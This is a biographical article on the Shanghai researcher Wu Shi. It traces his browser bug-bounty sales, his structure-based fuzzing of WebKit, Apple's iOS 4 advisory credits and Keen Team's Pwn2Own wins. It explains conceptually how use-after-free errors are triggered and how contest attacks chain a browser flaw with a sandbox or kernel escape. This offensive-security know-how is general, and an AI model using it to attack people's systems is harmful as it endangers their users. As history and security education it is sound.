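# Wu Shi: from independent vulnerability hunter to Keen Team and Tencent Keen Security Lab

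## The trade in software flaws and how Wu Shi entered it

Wu Shi (吴石) is a security researcher in Shanghai who became known around 2010 for the number of flaws he found in web browsers, especially Apple's Safari. He started as an independent bug hunter, then became a leading figure in Keen Team, a Shanghai group that entered hacking contests. He later headed Keen Security Lab, which the Chinese internet company Tencent formed from that team in January 2016. The Pwnie Awards, which security researchers give to one another, credit him with "setting the bug bounty payday standard since the concept was invented". A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw.

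The main account of how he came to live off such payments is a July 2010 Forbes profile, "What This Chinese Hacker Could Teach Apple". The news site LinuxSecurity now lists its link to the original as dead, but the text survives in a repost by the blogger xiao_cai7 (2010), *Chinese Apple hacker*. Forbes interviewed Wu Shi by e-mail and instant messenger, and most of the profile's biographical details come from him.

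### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner does not want. An exploit is working code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maker has no fix for yet, usually because the maker does not know about it.

Exploiting a vulnerability can be much harder than finding it. A researcher may know only that a certain web page crashes a browser in a way that looks dangerous. To take over the computer, an attacker still has to get past the operating system's defences. In an interview that OSNews summarised, the American researcher Charlie Miller, who had won a prize with an exploit for Safari, said that all browsers have holes but that exploiting them was easier on a Mac than on Windows. On the Mac of that time, Miller knew exactly where in memory the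 attack code would land, and the machine would run it. Windows put the code somewhere unpredictable and blocked it from running. Google's Chrome browser added a sandbox, which limits what a hijacked browser can access, so an attacker needed a second flaw to get out.

Those who pay for flaws differ in how much of this work they require. Google's reward programme for Chrome does not require an exploit, as the Chromium Blog told researchers comparing it with the Pwn2Own contest. Pwn2Own, first held in 2007, pays researchers for breaking into fully updated products with zero-days. Its organiser buys the winning flaws and reports them to the products' makers.

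In 2010 Wu Shi mainly looked for flaws. He used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs and studying the ones that make it crash. Aaron Portnoy, a research manager at one of the companies that bought flaws from him, told Forbes that Wu Shi did not analyse them deeply. This was not much of a handicap, because his buyers had staff to do the analysis.

### How a vulnerability buyer works

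A vulnerability buyer pays researchers for software flaws and passes them on to the software's maker. iDefense, owned by the internet firm VeriSign, was the only such buyer until the summer of 2005. Then TippingPoint, a division of the network-equipment maker 3Com, announced the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI). Within days iDefense doubled its prices, as Naraine reported in *Price War* (2005). Hackers at that week's Black Hat conference in Las Vegas were mostly pleased, and one who already sold to iDefense expected the highest bidder to win.

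The steps have changed little since. In ESJ's *Zero Day Initiative Trades "Points" for Vulnerabilities* (2005), 3Com said that a researcher would submit a flaw through a web portal, get an acknowledgement in about three business days, and hear within about a week whether there was an offer. Several things raised the price:

- many people use the product, or it is a valuable target such as a database or a firewall;
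- the flaw lets an attacker take control of a user's machine or a server;
- the flaw is present in the product's default settings.

3Com also considered whether the attacker would first have to trick someone into doing something. A researcher who disliked the offer could decline it, and 3Com would not keep the information.

Before making an offer, the buyer's staff check that the flaw is real and how serious it is. Under the current procedure, described in Zero Day Initiative's *How It Works*, the researcher is paid on accepting the offer, and the software's maker learns of the flaw afterwards. The sale is exclusive, and Zero Day Initiative's *FAQs* warn that anyone who breaks exclusivity can no longer take part. The *FAQs* also say that when two people submit the same flaw, only the first whose report the staff can verify gets paid, which favours people who find flaws quickly. Sellers may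 hide their names from the public and the maker, but they must identify themselves to the buyer.

TippingPoint earned back the money it spent on flaws by selling intrusion-prevention systems, which inspect the traffic on a company's network and block attacks. Once it bought a flaw, it could write a filter to block attacks that used the flaw and send the filter to its customers before the software's maker had a fix. It described the filter to customers only vaguely so that nobody could work out the flaw from the description. 3Com's chief technology officer, Marc Willebeek-LeMair, explained the motive in ESJ, saying that the sooner the company knew of a flaw, the sooner it could protect its customers.

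Meanwhile the maker gets a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem. When the fix is ready, both sides publish advisories, and the buyer's advisory names the researcher unless he prefers otherwise. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) gives makers 120 days, according to its *About Us* page, after which it may publish a limited warning without them. Wu Shi's early sales came under looser terms. Prince reported in *HP Changes TippingPoint ZDI Disclosure Policy* (2010) that Hewlett-Packard, which acquired ZDI along with 3Com, announced a six-month limit only on August 4, 2010, about two weeks after the Forbes profile. A slow maker could leave everyone except the buyer's customers exposed for a long time, and Gorenc recalled in *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative* (2020) that makers had once taken more than 180 days to respond.

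One of Wu Shi's own sales went much faster. The flaw was in WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari. If a web page applied a text transformation to text in a particular IBM character set, WebKit tried to use an object that did not exist, and an attacker could use that error to take control of the browser. The victim only had to open a malicious page or file. The Zero Day Initiative told Apple about the flaw on May 3, 2010, and the two made it public on June 8, 36 days later, crediting "wushi of team509", the name and group under which he then reported. The advisory, *ZDI-10-093* (Zero Day Initiative, 2010), also gives the number of the filter that protected TippingPoint's customers.

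### Reporting to the maker, or selling in secret

A researcher could also take a flaw directly to the software's maker, but in 2010 that paid less, and often nothing. Google started paying for Chrome flaws in January of that year, with a top reward of $1,337, while Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, paid $500. In July Mozilla raised its reward to $3,000, and two days later Google raised its top reward to $3,133.70, as Goodin (2010) reported in The Register. Chromium Blog's *Celebrating Six Months of Chromium Security Rewards* (2010) judged the programme a success, and some of the people who reported flaws had told Google that the money drew them in.

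Microsoft would not pay for flaws. A company official ruled it out that same month in Threatpost's *Microsoft Says No to Paying Bug Bounties*, as Kevin Kean, the head of its security response centre, had done five years earlier. But Kean told Naraine that Microsoft was happy with any outside buyer's programme that reported flaws early and responsibly. Apple had no public bounty programme in 2010. Wu, who mostly found flaws in Safari and Internet Explorer, could report them to Apple and Microsoft in return for public acknowledgement, or sell them to a middleman who would also report them to the companies.

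The third outlet was a buyer who would not tell the software's maker about the flaw. A Slashdot contributor described a growing underground trade in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities On the Market* (2010) and contrasted it with the "white markets" run by VeriSign, TippingPoint and Google. An underground buyer wants a flaw to stay open, because a fix ends its usefulness for breaking into things, whereas ZDI pays for a flaw that it is about to help close. This largely explains why secret buyers pay more.

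Some of them later did business openly. In September 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to break into iOS 9, the iPhone's new operating system, and said it sold such tools to spy agencies and corporations, according to Fortune's *Threat Sheet* (2015). When Apple set up a bounty programme in August 2016, a broker outbid it by hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a Fortune headline published within the week.

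### From Fudan University to full-time bug hunting

Wu Shi was 35 when Forbes profiled him. He had his first ideas about fuzzing while studying at Fudan University in Shanghai, though Forbes does not say what he studied or when. In 2006 he was working for a small IT firm that did not share in China's stock market boom. "I fell deeper and deeper into despair," he said, adding that his pay was not even enough to feed him.

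He left and started his own company, built on peer-to-peer file sharing, in which users' computers pass files directly to one another. A large customer commissioned a major project and then refused to pay for it. His partner took another job, and the company collapsed. Forbes doesn't name either company, the partner, or the customer, so an outsider could check little of this account.

After that he began setting up a security consultancy and returned to the fuzzing ideas of his student days. Using them, he found several flaws in Microsoft's software and reported them to the company, whose stated policy was not to pay for them. Then a friend told him about programmes that bought flaws. "From that time on, I became a full-time bug hunter," he told Forbes. The magazine's count of his browser flaws starts in 2007.

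Living in Shanghai did not stop him from selling to American companies. ZDI's present *FAQs* say that US law keeps it from accepting researchers who live in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. China is not on that list, and the programme was buying from him by 2010.

### Prices and earnings

Forbes reported that ZDI had paid Wu Shi at least $5,000 for each of 50 flaws, and that iDefense had sometimes paid more than $10,000 for a single one. ZDI had also given him "platinum" status, the top level of its loyalty scheme, which came with a $20,000 bonus and a free trip to the Black Hat conference. He would not say how much he had received in total.

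On these figures, Wu earned more than $280,000. Fifty flaws at $5,000 each come to $250,000, the bonus adds $20,000, and at least one sale to iDefense adds more than $10,000. The total was probably higher, since $5,000 was the lowest price ZDI paid him and Forbes does not say how many flaws iDefense bought.

Forbes describes the count in two different ways, however. Near the top of the profile, it reports that he sold more than 50 flaws in the past year to programmes "like" ZDI and iDefense. Further down, it attributes the 50 to ZDI alone and gives no period. If 50 was the figure for both buyers together, some of those flaws went to iDefense at prices nobody has stated, and the minimum is less certain than it looks. The total also cannot be read as a year's income.

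The individual prices fit what other sources say about the two buyers. ESJ reported the same $20,000 for platinum status when ZDI opened in 2005 (it is now $25,000). ESJ also said that researchers earned points instead of cash for each flaw, which looks like a misunderstanding. IT World Canada reported at the time that TippingPoint would pay up to $2,000 for a verified flaw, and under the present rules a seller gets a point for every dollar in addition to the money. Wu Shi's $5,000 was well above that opening limit, so either prices had risen a good deal in five years or serious browser flaws fetched more than the advertised maximum. Naraine had learned that an Internet Explorer flaw, with code to demonstrate it, could bring more than $6,000 from iDefense even before the company doubled its rates, so a price of more than $10,000 in 2010 is unsurprising.

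He was a big supplier by the standards of the trade. From all its researchers combined, ZDI bought two Apple flaws in 2006 and 52 in 2010, by Gorenc's count.

### Whom he would sell to

Wu Shi told Forbes that he sold only to buyers who "don't do evil" and who report the flaws to the software's maker. He said black-market buyers had offered ten times ZDI's price for some of his Internet Explorer flaws, which would be at least $50,000 per flaw based on the minimum ZDI paid him. Forbes adds that he also turned down such offers to avoid the risks of dealing with criminals.

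Wu is the only source for both the rule and the offers. Forbes names no black-market buyer and cites no message or witness. The offers are believable because a flaw is worth much more to someone who wants it to stay unpatched, but the published prices do not confirm them. Zerodium's million-dollar price came five years later and was for a complete break into a phone, which takes far more work than finding one browser flaw.

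The rule can be only partly checked. Advisories with his name on them prove that he sold flaws to a buyer who informed the maker, but not that he sold nothing to anyone else. He also had a business reason to follow the rule, at least for flaws he had already sold, because ZDI demanded exclusivity and he could have lost his best customer by selling a flaw twice.

Forbes raised the matter because of where he lived. Hackers who seemed to be working from China had recently broken into Google, Intel, Yahoo and other companies through a flaw in Internet Explorer, and Forbes pointed out that methods like Wu Shi's could have found the flaw. The profile neither suggests nor offers evidence that he was involved in those attacks.

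## How Wu Shi found browser flaws, and what Apple's records show

Wu Shi used his own fuzzing program to find the flaws he sold. Browsers suit fuzzing well because they have to open pages written by strangers and try to display even badly written ones. Any page that crashes a browser may point to a vulnerability.

5up3rh3i (2016), in *模糊测试在非内存型漏洞挖掘中的应用*, a set of slides on the blog of the Chinese security firm Knownsec, describes the usual routine:

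1. A program generates unexpected inputs.
2. The fuzzer opens each input in the software under test, without a break, and restarts the software after every crash.
3. It saves each crash with the input that caused it, groups the crashes that look alike, and drops those it cannot reproduce.

The remaining crashes still need the closer analysis that Wu Shi largely left to his buyers.

### Changing values or changing the structure

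5up3rh3i separates an input's template, such as the rules of a file format, from the values that fill it. A simple fuzzer keeps the template and changes the values. For example, it might put 100,000 random letters where a program expects a short name, which crashes the program if its author set aside too little memory.

On a web page there is also the structure to change. Authors write pages in HTML, a language of nested elements, and the browser turns them into a tree in which each element hangs from the one that contains it. A harmless shopping page might produce this tree:

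```
section
├── heading "Shopping"
└── list
    ├── item "apples"
    └── item "pears"
```

Replacing "pears" with a very long word leaves the tree as it was. A structural fuzzer could keep every word and move the elements:

```
section
├── item "pears"
└── list
    └── item "apples"
        └── heading "Shopping"
```

Few people would write a list item outside any list, but a browser still recognises this page as HTML and displays it.

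Wu Shi described his method similarly in the Forbes profile that xiao_cai7 reposted. "My fuzzing framework focuses on the software's structure, not the details," he said. His algorithm alters the whole file, making as many changes as it can while a browser still recognises the result as HTML. This limit matters because a browser would not build a tree from a file it didn't recognise as HTML.

Aaron Portnoy, a research manager at ZDI, told Forbes that such files contain complex hierarchies, and that Wu Shi could change how the whole "relationship tree" worked. "A lot of people fuzz data. He fuzzes relationships," Portnoy said, adding that this caught flaws other approaches could not. Portnoy was in a good position to judge because he had examined Wu Shi's findings, but Wu Shi was also one of his suppliers.

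The number of possible trees grows very fast as elements are added. By Cayley's formula, *n* different elements under a fixed top element can form (*n* + 1)^(*n* − 1) trees, ignoring the order of neighbours. The four elements of the shopping page can form 125 trees, and ten elements can form about 2.4 billion.

Nobody can test every possible file, so speed matters. Wu Shi used his own Apache Tomcat server, which let him test files faster than the average researcher. Tomcat sends web pages to browsers, so it presumably delivered the test pages to the browser he was fuzzing, although Forbes wrote that he threw the files at the server. The profile doesn't explain how his algorithm chose its changes, so nobody could rebuild it from that description.

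### Why rearranged pages expose use-after-free errors

A use-after-free is a memory error in which a program goes on using an object it has already discarded. A browser keeps an object in memory for each element of a page, and other parts of the browser store that object's address. On the rearranged shopping page, the error could happen like this:

1. The user selects the heading, and the browser's selection code stores the heading's address.
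2. A script on the page removes the list item that contains the heading. The browser discards the heading and frees its memory.
3. The selection code keeps the old address by mistake.
4. The page creates new data, which the browser happens to store in the freed memory.
5. The browser redraws the selection and treats the new data as the heading.

Often the browser just crashes. But an attacker who controls the new data can include a false address that leads the browser to the attacker's code.

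The error can also go unnoticed, because the old contents may still be in memory when the browser reads them. People who fuzz browsers therefore use tools that crash the browser as soon as it makes such an error. Fratric (2017), of Google's zero-day research team Project Zero, tested WebKit in a build that checks memory use as it runs. He had no such build of Internet Explorer, so he turned on a Windows debugging feature called page heap. Forbes doesn't mention whether Wu Shi used anything similar.

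Rearranging a page provokes these errors because each time the browser moves or removes an element, it has to update every address that refers to that element. Wrongly nested tags can also cause them, even before any script runs. A tag marks where an element starts or ends, and an author may close two elements in the wrong order, as in `<b>one <i>two</b> three</i>`, where the bold text ends in the middle of the italic text. Elements in a tree cannot overlap, so browsers typically repair the page by splitting the italic element in two, which involves creating and moving objects while the page is still loading.

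CVE-2010-0050 was a flaw in this part of WebKit (a CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue). Apple's *About the security content of iOS 4* describes it as a use-after-free in the handling of incorrectly nested HTML tags. A malicious website could use it to crash the program or possibly run code. Apple fixed it by tracking memory references better, and credited "wushi of team509", working with ZDI.

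Several other flaws Wu Shi found on the list fit the same pattern. One involved removing elements that contain other elements. Another, much like the example above, involved a selection on a page whose layout changes. A third involved the style rule for formatting the first letter of a paragraph, which makes the browser separate that letter from text written as one piece.

Other researchers also found similar flaws. Mark Dowd of Azimuth Security reported a use-after-free in the command that removes an element from its parent, and James Robinson of Google reported one in the drawing of subtrees. Apple does not record how researchers found the flaws, so its list cannot confirm Portnoy's view that Wu Shi's fuzzer caught flaws others could not.

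### Recounting the iOS 4 advisory

Apple released iOS 4, a new version of the iPhone's operating system, on June 21, 2010. A post on Forbes's Firewall blog, *Google, Chinese Researcher Find More iPhone Security Bugs Than Apple* (2010), counted 64 fixed flaws in Apple's security advisory. Apple had found six, Google 12, and "Wushi" 15. Charlie Miller, the Safari prize-winner, told the blog it was a "distressing situation" that outsiders were finding nearly ten times as many flaws in Apple's products as Apple was. He suggested that Apple hire Wushi, who could apparently find more than twice as many as its whole security team. The longer profile repeated the count and the suggestion in July.

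Forbes's figures match the e-mail that Apple (2010) sent to its security mailing list on the day of the release. Apple has changed the list since then, and a count of the web version comes out differently:

| | E-mail of June 21, 2010 | Web version now |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 64 | 66 |
| Entries crediting Apple | 6 | 6 |
| Entries crediting Google staff | 12 | 12 |
| Entries crediting wushi | 15 | 17 |
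| – of these, through ZDI | 11 | 14 |
| – of these, use-after-free | 8 | 10 |
| Entries without any credit | 7 | 7 |

Apple twice listed one of the flaws it credited to Google, so the correct count for Google is 11. Forbes's total of 64 flaws is still right because another entry covers two flaws.

Wu Shi gained his two extra credits when Apple corrected the list. CVE-2010-0048, a use-after-free in reading XML documents, had no credit in the e-mail. Apple originally named only Matthieu Bonetti of the French security firm VUPEN for CVE-2010-1392, a flaw in drawing buttons. It now names both men, so in at least that case someone else found the same flaw.

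All the flaws credited to him were in WebKit, which accounts for 50 of the entries, as MacRumors' *iOS 4 Addresses Over 60 Security Vulnerabilities* (2010) also reported. Without the duplicate, Apple now credits Wu, who worked for neither Apple nor Google, with 17 of 49 WebKit flaws, or just over a third. It also credits him with half of the 20 WebKit flaws it calls use-after-free.

He may not have done all the work himself, however. Each of the 17 credits names team509, which Forbes described only as a group. In the e-mail, Apple credited three of the flaws to "wushi&Z", so at least one other person seems to have taken part. The web version keeps "Z" for only one of them, CVE-2010-1397. Neither Apple nor Forbes identifies Z or names any other member of team509.

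Fourteen of the flaws reached Apple through ZDI. Apple named no buyer for the other three. It did name iDefense in another researcher's entry, so Wu Shi probably reported these three directly, in which case nobody paid him for them.

A credit is good evidence that Apple received a report and found a real flaw worth fixing, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the flaw was. All 17 entries have the same warning, that a malicious website may crash the program or run an attacker's code. Apple uses that sentence for nearly every memory error on the list, and it does not mean anyone had written a working exploit.

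The advisory is also a poor measure of how much he found in a given period. Some of its entries have CVE numbers from 2009, so Apple was fixing flaws that had been known for a while. It also omits a flaw involving an IBM character set, which ZDI and Apple had made public on June 8 with credit to him. Adding up several advisories could count the same flaw more than once, because Safari on the Mac also uses WebKit. One entry for iOS 4 lists the affected systems as Mac OS X and Windows, apparently copied from an advisory for desktop Safari.

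Miller's comparison with Apple's own team has another weakness. "Nearly ten times" is right only if outsiders found every flaw that Apple did not credit to itself, including the seven with no credit. One of those seven was Wu Shi's, but the list doesn't show who found the rest. More importantly, flaws that Apple's engineers caught before a product went on sale would not normally appear in an advisory, so the six credits are a poor measure of how many flaws the team found in total.

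The Forbes profile gives larger totals for Wu Shi, with more than 100 critical flaws found and reported in Internet Explorer, Safari, Chrome and other browsers since 2007. It also reports that more than half of the 50-odd flaws he had sold in the year before the profile were in Safari, which would be at least 26. The iOS 4 advisory and the June 8 disclosure together account for 15 that went through ZDI, so Apple's records support a good part of that figure. Forbes did not list the others.

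### Apple's security in 2010 and since

Wu Shi told Forbes that he concentrated on Apple's flaws because Apple clearly had not concentrated on them itself. He said Microsoft had spent years strengthening its software against attacks such as Code Red, a worm that spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in 2001. Criminals had mostly ignored Apple. He thought its small market share would no longer protect it now that more attackers were picking specific targets. "The iPhone and Mac OS are much easier to attack than Windows 7," he said, and he expected many attacks on Apple's software. Apple did not immediately respond to Forbes's request for comment.

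The number of flaws he found doesn't prove this. How easily an attacker can use a flaw depends on the system's other defences, and a product may have a long list of known flaws partly because a skilled person chose to search it. Miller's account of the Mac having weaker defences than Windows is better evidence, but it doesn't cover the iPhone.

These were opinions about the products of 2010. Less than four years later, a Chinese hacker who won $62,500 for breaking into Safari praised Apple's security, according to the headline *Chinese hacker cracks Safari, wins $62.5K, praises Apple’s security* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014). Attackers did take an interest in Apple, as Wu Shi had expected. *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Apple extended to older iPhones a fix for a flaw that attackers had already exploited. The 286 flaws in that headline, fixed across the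 iPhone and the Mac, far exceed the 64 of June 2010.

Fuzzing continued to turn up WebKit flaws long after 2010. When Fratric (2018) repeated his tests a year after the first round, most of the flaws he found had been in the code for more than six months, but only one had been there for more than a year. He had reported 14 others during that year, and those reports may have led to the removal of some older flaws. Still, the result suggests that new code kept introducing flaws, so a researcher with a good fuzzer could return to the same browser and find more.

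AI systems now do part of this work. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.1 and iPadOS 26.1*, from November 2025, credits five WebKit flaws to Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5.2 and iPadOS 26.5.2*, from June 2026, credits two researchers with finding a WebKit use-after-free using Anthropic's Claude, and credits three WebKit flaws at least partly to OpenAI's Codex Security. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6.1 and iPadOS 26.6.1*, from August 2026, credits Codex Security on nine more.

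## Keen Team: who founded it, and Wu Shi's part in it

In 2010 Wu Shi mainly looked for flaws. By March 2015 he was competing at Pwn2Own for Keen Team, whose researchers also turned flaws into working exploits.

### The company, the team and the contest

Researchers at Keen Cloud Tech, a Shanghai company, competed in hacking contests as Keen Team and from 2014 also ran their own, GeekPwn. Wang Qi, also known as Daniel Wang, was the company's chief executive and led the team. He had been a technical leader at Microsoft's security response centre in China, according to *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), a study of Chinese hacking contests published by ETH Zurich.

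The company supported itself with paid research. Vice reported in an April 2015 profile that Microsoft, Tencent and Google's Project Zero had all hired the team. The article quotes nobody from those companies and doesn't say how much they paid. Lu Jihui, a 24-year-old member, said prize money was not the team's main income, and Wang would not discuss salaries.

TechNode (2018) reported that Wang's team moved towards mobile security in 2012, as Chinese users took up phone apps such as WeChat and Alipay, and decided to enter Pwn2Own. Its success there led to business partnerships.

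Having foreign clients was a risk in China. After the government barred Windows 8 from its purchases in 2014, Wang worried that it would ban Microsoft completely. "We would be seen as spies," he told Vice, because his team would then have been taking money from foreign companies while looking for holes in Chinese systems.

GeekPwn covered phones, home devices and other smart products. The team modelled it on Pwn2Own and first held it in Beijing in 2014. Benincasa recounts that most of the Chinese companies the team invited declined because they feared for their reputations, and that some tried to disrupt the event. Microsoft and Google were involved by 2015. Wang kept running the contest after the research team became Tencent's laboratory in 2016, and TechNode still introduced him as the chief executive of "KEEN" in 2018. In texts written after 2015, KEEN can therefore mean Wang's contest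 business rather than the laboratory.

### Who founded it, and when

Vice and TechNode both wrote that Wang founded the team in 2011. They should probably count as one source, since both had interviewed Wang, and GeekPwn sponsored the TechNode article. Threatpost's *Keen Team of China Takes Down Safari and Flash at Pwn2Own* gives the date some separate support. It came out of a reporter's conversation with two other members, Fang Jiahong and Chen Liang, at the contest in Vancouver in March 2014. It described the team as having been active for two and a half years, which puts its start around September 2011.

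A founding date of 2014 is too late for Keen Team. SC Magazine (2013) described it as a squad from Keen Cloud Tech when reporting on a contest in November 2013. The team had existed for about two years when it first won at Pwn2Own in 2013, so later counts of its consecutive wins don't date its founding. Those counts start from the 2013 win: Wu Shi's 2015 Pwnie nomination mentions three years in a row, and Tencent Keen Security Lab counted a fourth in 2016.

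The evidence that Wu Shi was a founder is weaker. Vice does not mention Wu Shi, but Shanghai Daily's *Local geeks win big at hacking competition*, from March 2014, calls Keen Cloud Tech "a company founded by Chen [Liang], Wu and others". A month later Lv Yiping, the company's chief operating officer, gave an interview to a Chinese newspaper, and The Hacker News' *The Keen Team* (2014) introduced Lv as another co-founder.

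These accounts can all be true. Wang may have started the team and then set up the company with several partners, and "others" could include both him and Lv. A business registration could show who owned the company at the start, but none of the articles cites one.

Shanghai Daily was close to the events and had spoken to a company employee, but it got some details wrong. It said the three winners it named, including Wu Shi, were around 30, although he was 35 when Forbes profiled him in 2010. It also said the team's 2013 win came 21 days after Apple released the phone, but Apple had released the software update, not the phone, three weeks earlier. It is therefore reasonable to call Wu Shi a probable co-founder of the company, but not the founder of Keen Team. None of these articles gives his job title.

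Wu Shi also had a different background from many of his colleagues. He had studied at Fudan and worked for a small IT firm. Threatpost wrote that the team's members had known each other for most of a decade and had started out at Microsoft after studying at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Threatpost may have been generalising from the two men it met, because *Top Chinese hacking team reveals members' identities* (Liu, 2014) reported that Lv said only half the team came from Microsoft.

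### Why a contest takes more than one flaw

Someone who sells flaws in bulk can send a buyer one crash after another, but a Pwn2Own contestant has to take over a product in front of the organisers, and often needs more than one flaw to get past the sandbox. In 2015 the time limit was 30 minutes.

Keen Team's attack on Safari in 2014 had two stages, as Chen described them to Threatpost:

1. The first flaw was a heap overflow in WebKit. The browser wrote more data into a block of memory than the block could hold and overwrote what lay next to it. This let Chen run his own code, but only inside the sandbox.
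2. The second flaw was in the operating system. Chen used it to get past the sandbox and start a process with the same rights as the person using the Mac.

Each stage has to work reliably. If each of two stages succeeds nine times in ten, the whole attack succeeds about eight times in ten (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and every further stage lowers the odds. The product's maker can also ruin months of work by fixing any one of the flaws before the contest.

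The team divided up this work. Fang said his passion was digging for vulnerabilities, while Chen was good at exploiting them, and several others worked on finding flaws or on new ways to find them. Wang told Vice that the main method was to write automated programs that test a system for flaws. Wu Shi had been doing something similar with his fuzzer, which would have given him an obvious place in the team, but neither article describes his job.

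### The contest results, 2013 to 2015

| Contest | Target | Prize | Is Wu Shi named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, November 2013 | Safari on the iPhone | $27,500 | No |
| Vancouver, March 2014 | Safari on the Mac | $65,000 | Only by Shanghai Daily |
| Vancouver, March 2014 | Flash on Windows 8.1 | $75,000, shared | Only by Shanghai Daily |
| Vancouver, March 2015 | Flash, plus a Windows font flaw | $85,000, shared | Yes |
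| Vancouver, March 2015 | Reader, plus another font flaw | $55,000, shared | By CDRinfo, not by Threatpost |

Keen Team's first win came at Mobile Pwn2Own, a separate contest for phones. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Demo Two iPhone Exploits via Safari at Mobile Pwn2Own* reports that a team of eight captured a user's Facebook credentials from an iPhone in one demonstration and stole a photo in another. The first demonstration took about 30 seconds. Keen Team missed the full $40,000 prize because its exploit did not escape Safari's sandbox, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple iPhone 5, Samsung Galaxy S4 Fall to Hackers*.

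GeekPwn later called KEEN the first Asian team to win prizes at Pwn2Own in a press release. If so, it was only narrowly first, since a Japanese team won $40,000 at the same event for breaking into a Samsung phone.

Zero Day Initiative's *(Mobile Pwn2Own) Apple iOS Safari DocumentOrderedMap Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2013), the organiser's advisory, describes a use-after-free in WebKit, set off by changes to a page's elements. The advisory credits only "KEENTeam", so it doesn't show whether Wu Shi, who specialised in this kind of flaw in 2010, helped find it. It gives August 28 as the date the flaw was reported to Apple, more than two months before the contest. If that date is right, Apple had known about the flaw for nearly two months when it released the version of iOS that the team broke.

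#### Safari and Flash in 2014

Chen Liang was 28 and had degrees from Jiao Tong and Fudan. Shanghai Daily and The Hacker News both called him the team's leader, presumably meaning its leader at the contest. To prepare, he shut himself in a rented house for two months, slept six hours a day and spent the rest of his time on code. He found a vulnerability on March 1, about two weeks before the contest, and compared finding it to winning the lottery. Elmer-DeWitt reported that the Safari attack took three months to perfect, which may include work by other people.

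On the day, by most accounts, hacking Safari took 20 seconds and hacking Flash took 15, though Shanghai Daily reverses the times. Vice counted Windows 8.1 as a third program that Chen had hacked, but it was the operating system Flash was running on.

Sources also disagree about the Safari prize. Threatpost gave it as $40,000, and Elmer-DeWitt corrected his figure to $62,500. The best-supported figure is $65,000, which Shanghai Daily attributed to the organisers and Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2014 ends, $850k distributed to successful hackers* (2014) also gives. Chen split the $75,000 Flash prize equally with Zhao Zeguang, who entered under the name Team509. The team planned to give part of its winnings to the families of people missing on Malaysia Airlines flight MH370.

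After winning, Chen told Threatpost that flaws in Apple's system were very difficult to exploit even once found, and that OS X was in general more secure than other operating systems. The hard part was escaping Safari's sandbox, because it exposed much less to attack than Internet Explorer's did. Four years earlier, Wu Shi had called the Mac much easier to attack than Windows 7, but Apple strengthened the Mac in between, so the two men do not necessarily disagree. Chen also told CNET that the Mac was harder to attack than iOS 7 because Apple updated the Mac more often, as Elmer-DeWitt noted.

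Only Shanghai Daily names Wu Shi among the people who broke into Safari and Flash in 2014. Threatpost wrote that Fang and Chen represented the team, and Help Net Security credited the Safari attack to Chen. Zero Day Initiative, the organiser, named Zhao and Chen for the Flash attack in *(Pwn2Own) Adobe Flash Display Object Memory Corruption Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2014). Wu Shi may well have helped beforehand, since an employee told Shanghai Daily that the company's staff had done a great deal of preliminary work.

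Zhao is a stronger link to Wu Shi's earlier career. Team509, the group named in Wu Shi's 2010 credits, evidently still existed alongside Keen Team. Both of Zhao's names begin with Z, so he could be the "Z" who shared some of those credits, though no source says so. The Flash flaw was also a familiar type, since it involved changing an object's parent when the program was not written to handle it.

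#### Flash, Reader and Windows fonts in 2015

In 2015 the Pwn2Own organisers did name Wu Shi. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $317,500 on First Day of Pwn2Own 2015* (2015), citing results published by Hewlett-Packard, lists Zhao of Team509 and "Peter [Hlavaty], Jihui Lu, and wushi of KeenTeam" as the winners against Flash.

They used a heap overflow to run code in Flash on 64-bit Windows, then exploited a second flaw in how Windows handled TrueType fonts. Windows processed these fonts in its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw there could give an attacker control of the whole machine. The Flash exploit earned $60,000 and the font flaw another $25,000. The Flash exploit took 30 seconds, according to Threatpost (2015).

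For Adobe Reader, the team worked with Mao Jun of Tencent PC Manager, the group that makes Tencent's security software for Windows. They exploited an integer overflow, an error in which a number becomes too large for the space allotted to it, and then used a different font flaw to take over the system. Threatpost named only Lu and Mao, while CDRinfo (2015) also listed wushi. The Reader exploit earned $30,000 rather than the full prize, which went only to the first contestant to break a product, because the French researcher Nicolas Joly had already broken Reader. The font flaw earned another $25,000.

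By these figures, Keen Team and its partners won $140,000 in 2015. Benincasa puts the total at $125,000, and Vice's figures add up to $130,000. SecurityWeek's breakdown is more reliable because it draws on the organiser's post.

### The Pwnie nomination

Later in 2015, Wu Shi was nominated for the Pwnie lifetime achievement award. The Pwnie Awards text praises his effect on bug bounties and credits his work in browser exploitation, phone hacking and vulnerability research with leading to Keen Team's three consecutive years of wins. It adds that he was still presenting his results at conferences.

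The nomination gives Wu Shi a larger part in the team's success than the contest results do. The results list him only in 2015, while the nomination also covers 2013 and 2014. Contest credits can easily omit someone who finds flaws or trains colleagues, so the nomination may be more accurate. But it was written to make a case for him, and it doesn't specify which flaws he found.

Tencent Keen Security Lab later said he was nominated for ten years of continuous contribution to security research. That figure is slightly too high if he became a full-time bug hunter only after leaving the IT firm where he was working in 2006. The laboratory also reported two nominations that year for the team's work on gaining higher privileges, one for the Windows font flaws and one for Ping Pong Root, a way to take full control of Android phones. None of the three nominations won, and the lifetime award went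 to the German researcher Halvar Flake, according to the Pwnie Awards list of winners.

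## Tencent Keen Security Lab: Wu Shi's role and later record

Many of Keen Team's core members moved to Tencent when Keen Security Lab opened in January 2016. They included Wu Shi, Chen Liang, who had broken into Safari and Flash in 2014, and Lv Yiping, the former chief operating officer of Keen Cloud Tech. Wang Qi kept the GeekPwn contest, which Benincasa reports still runs as GeekCon.

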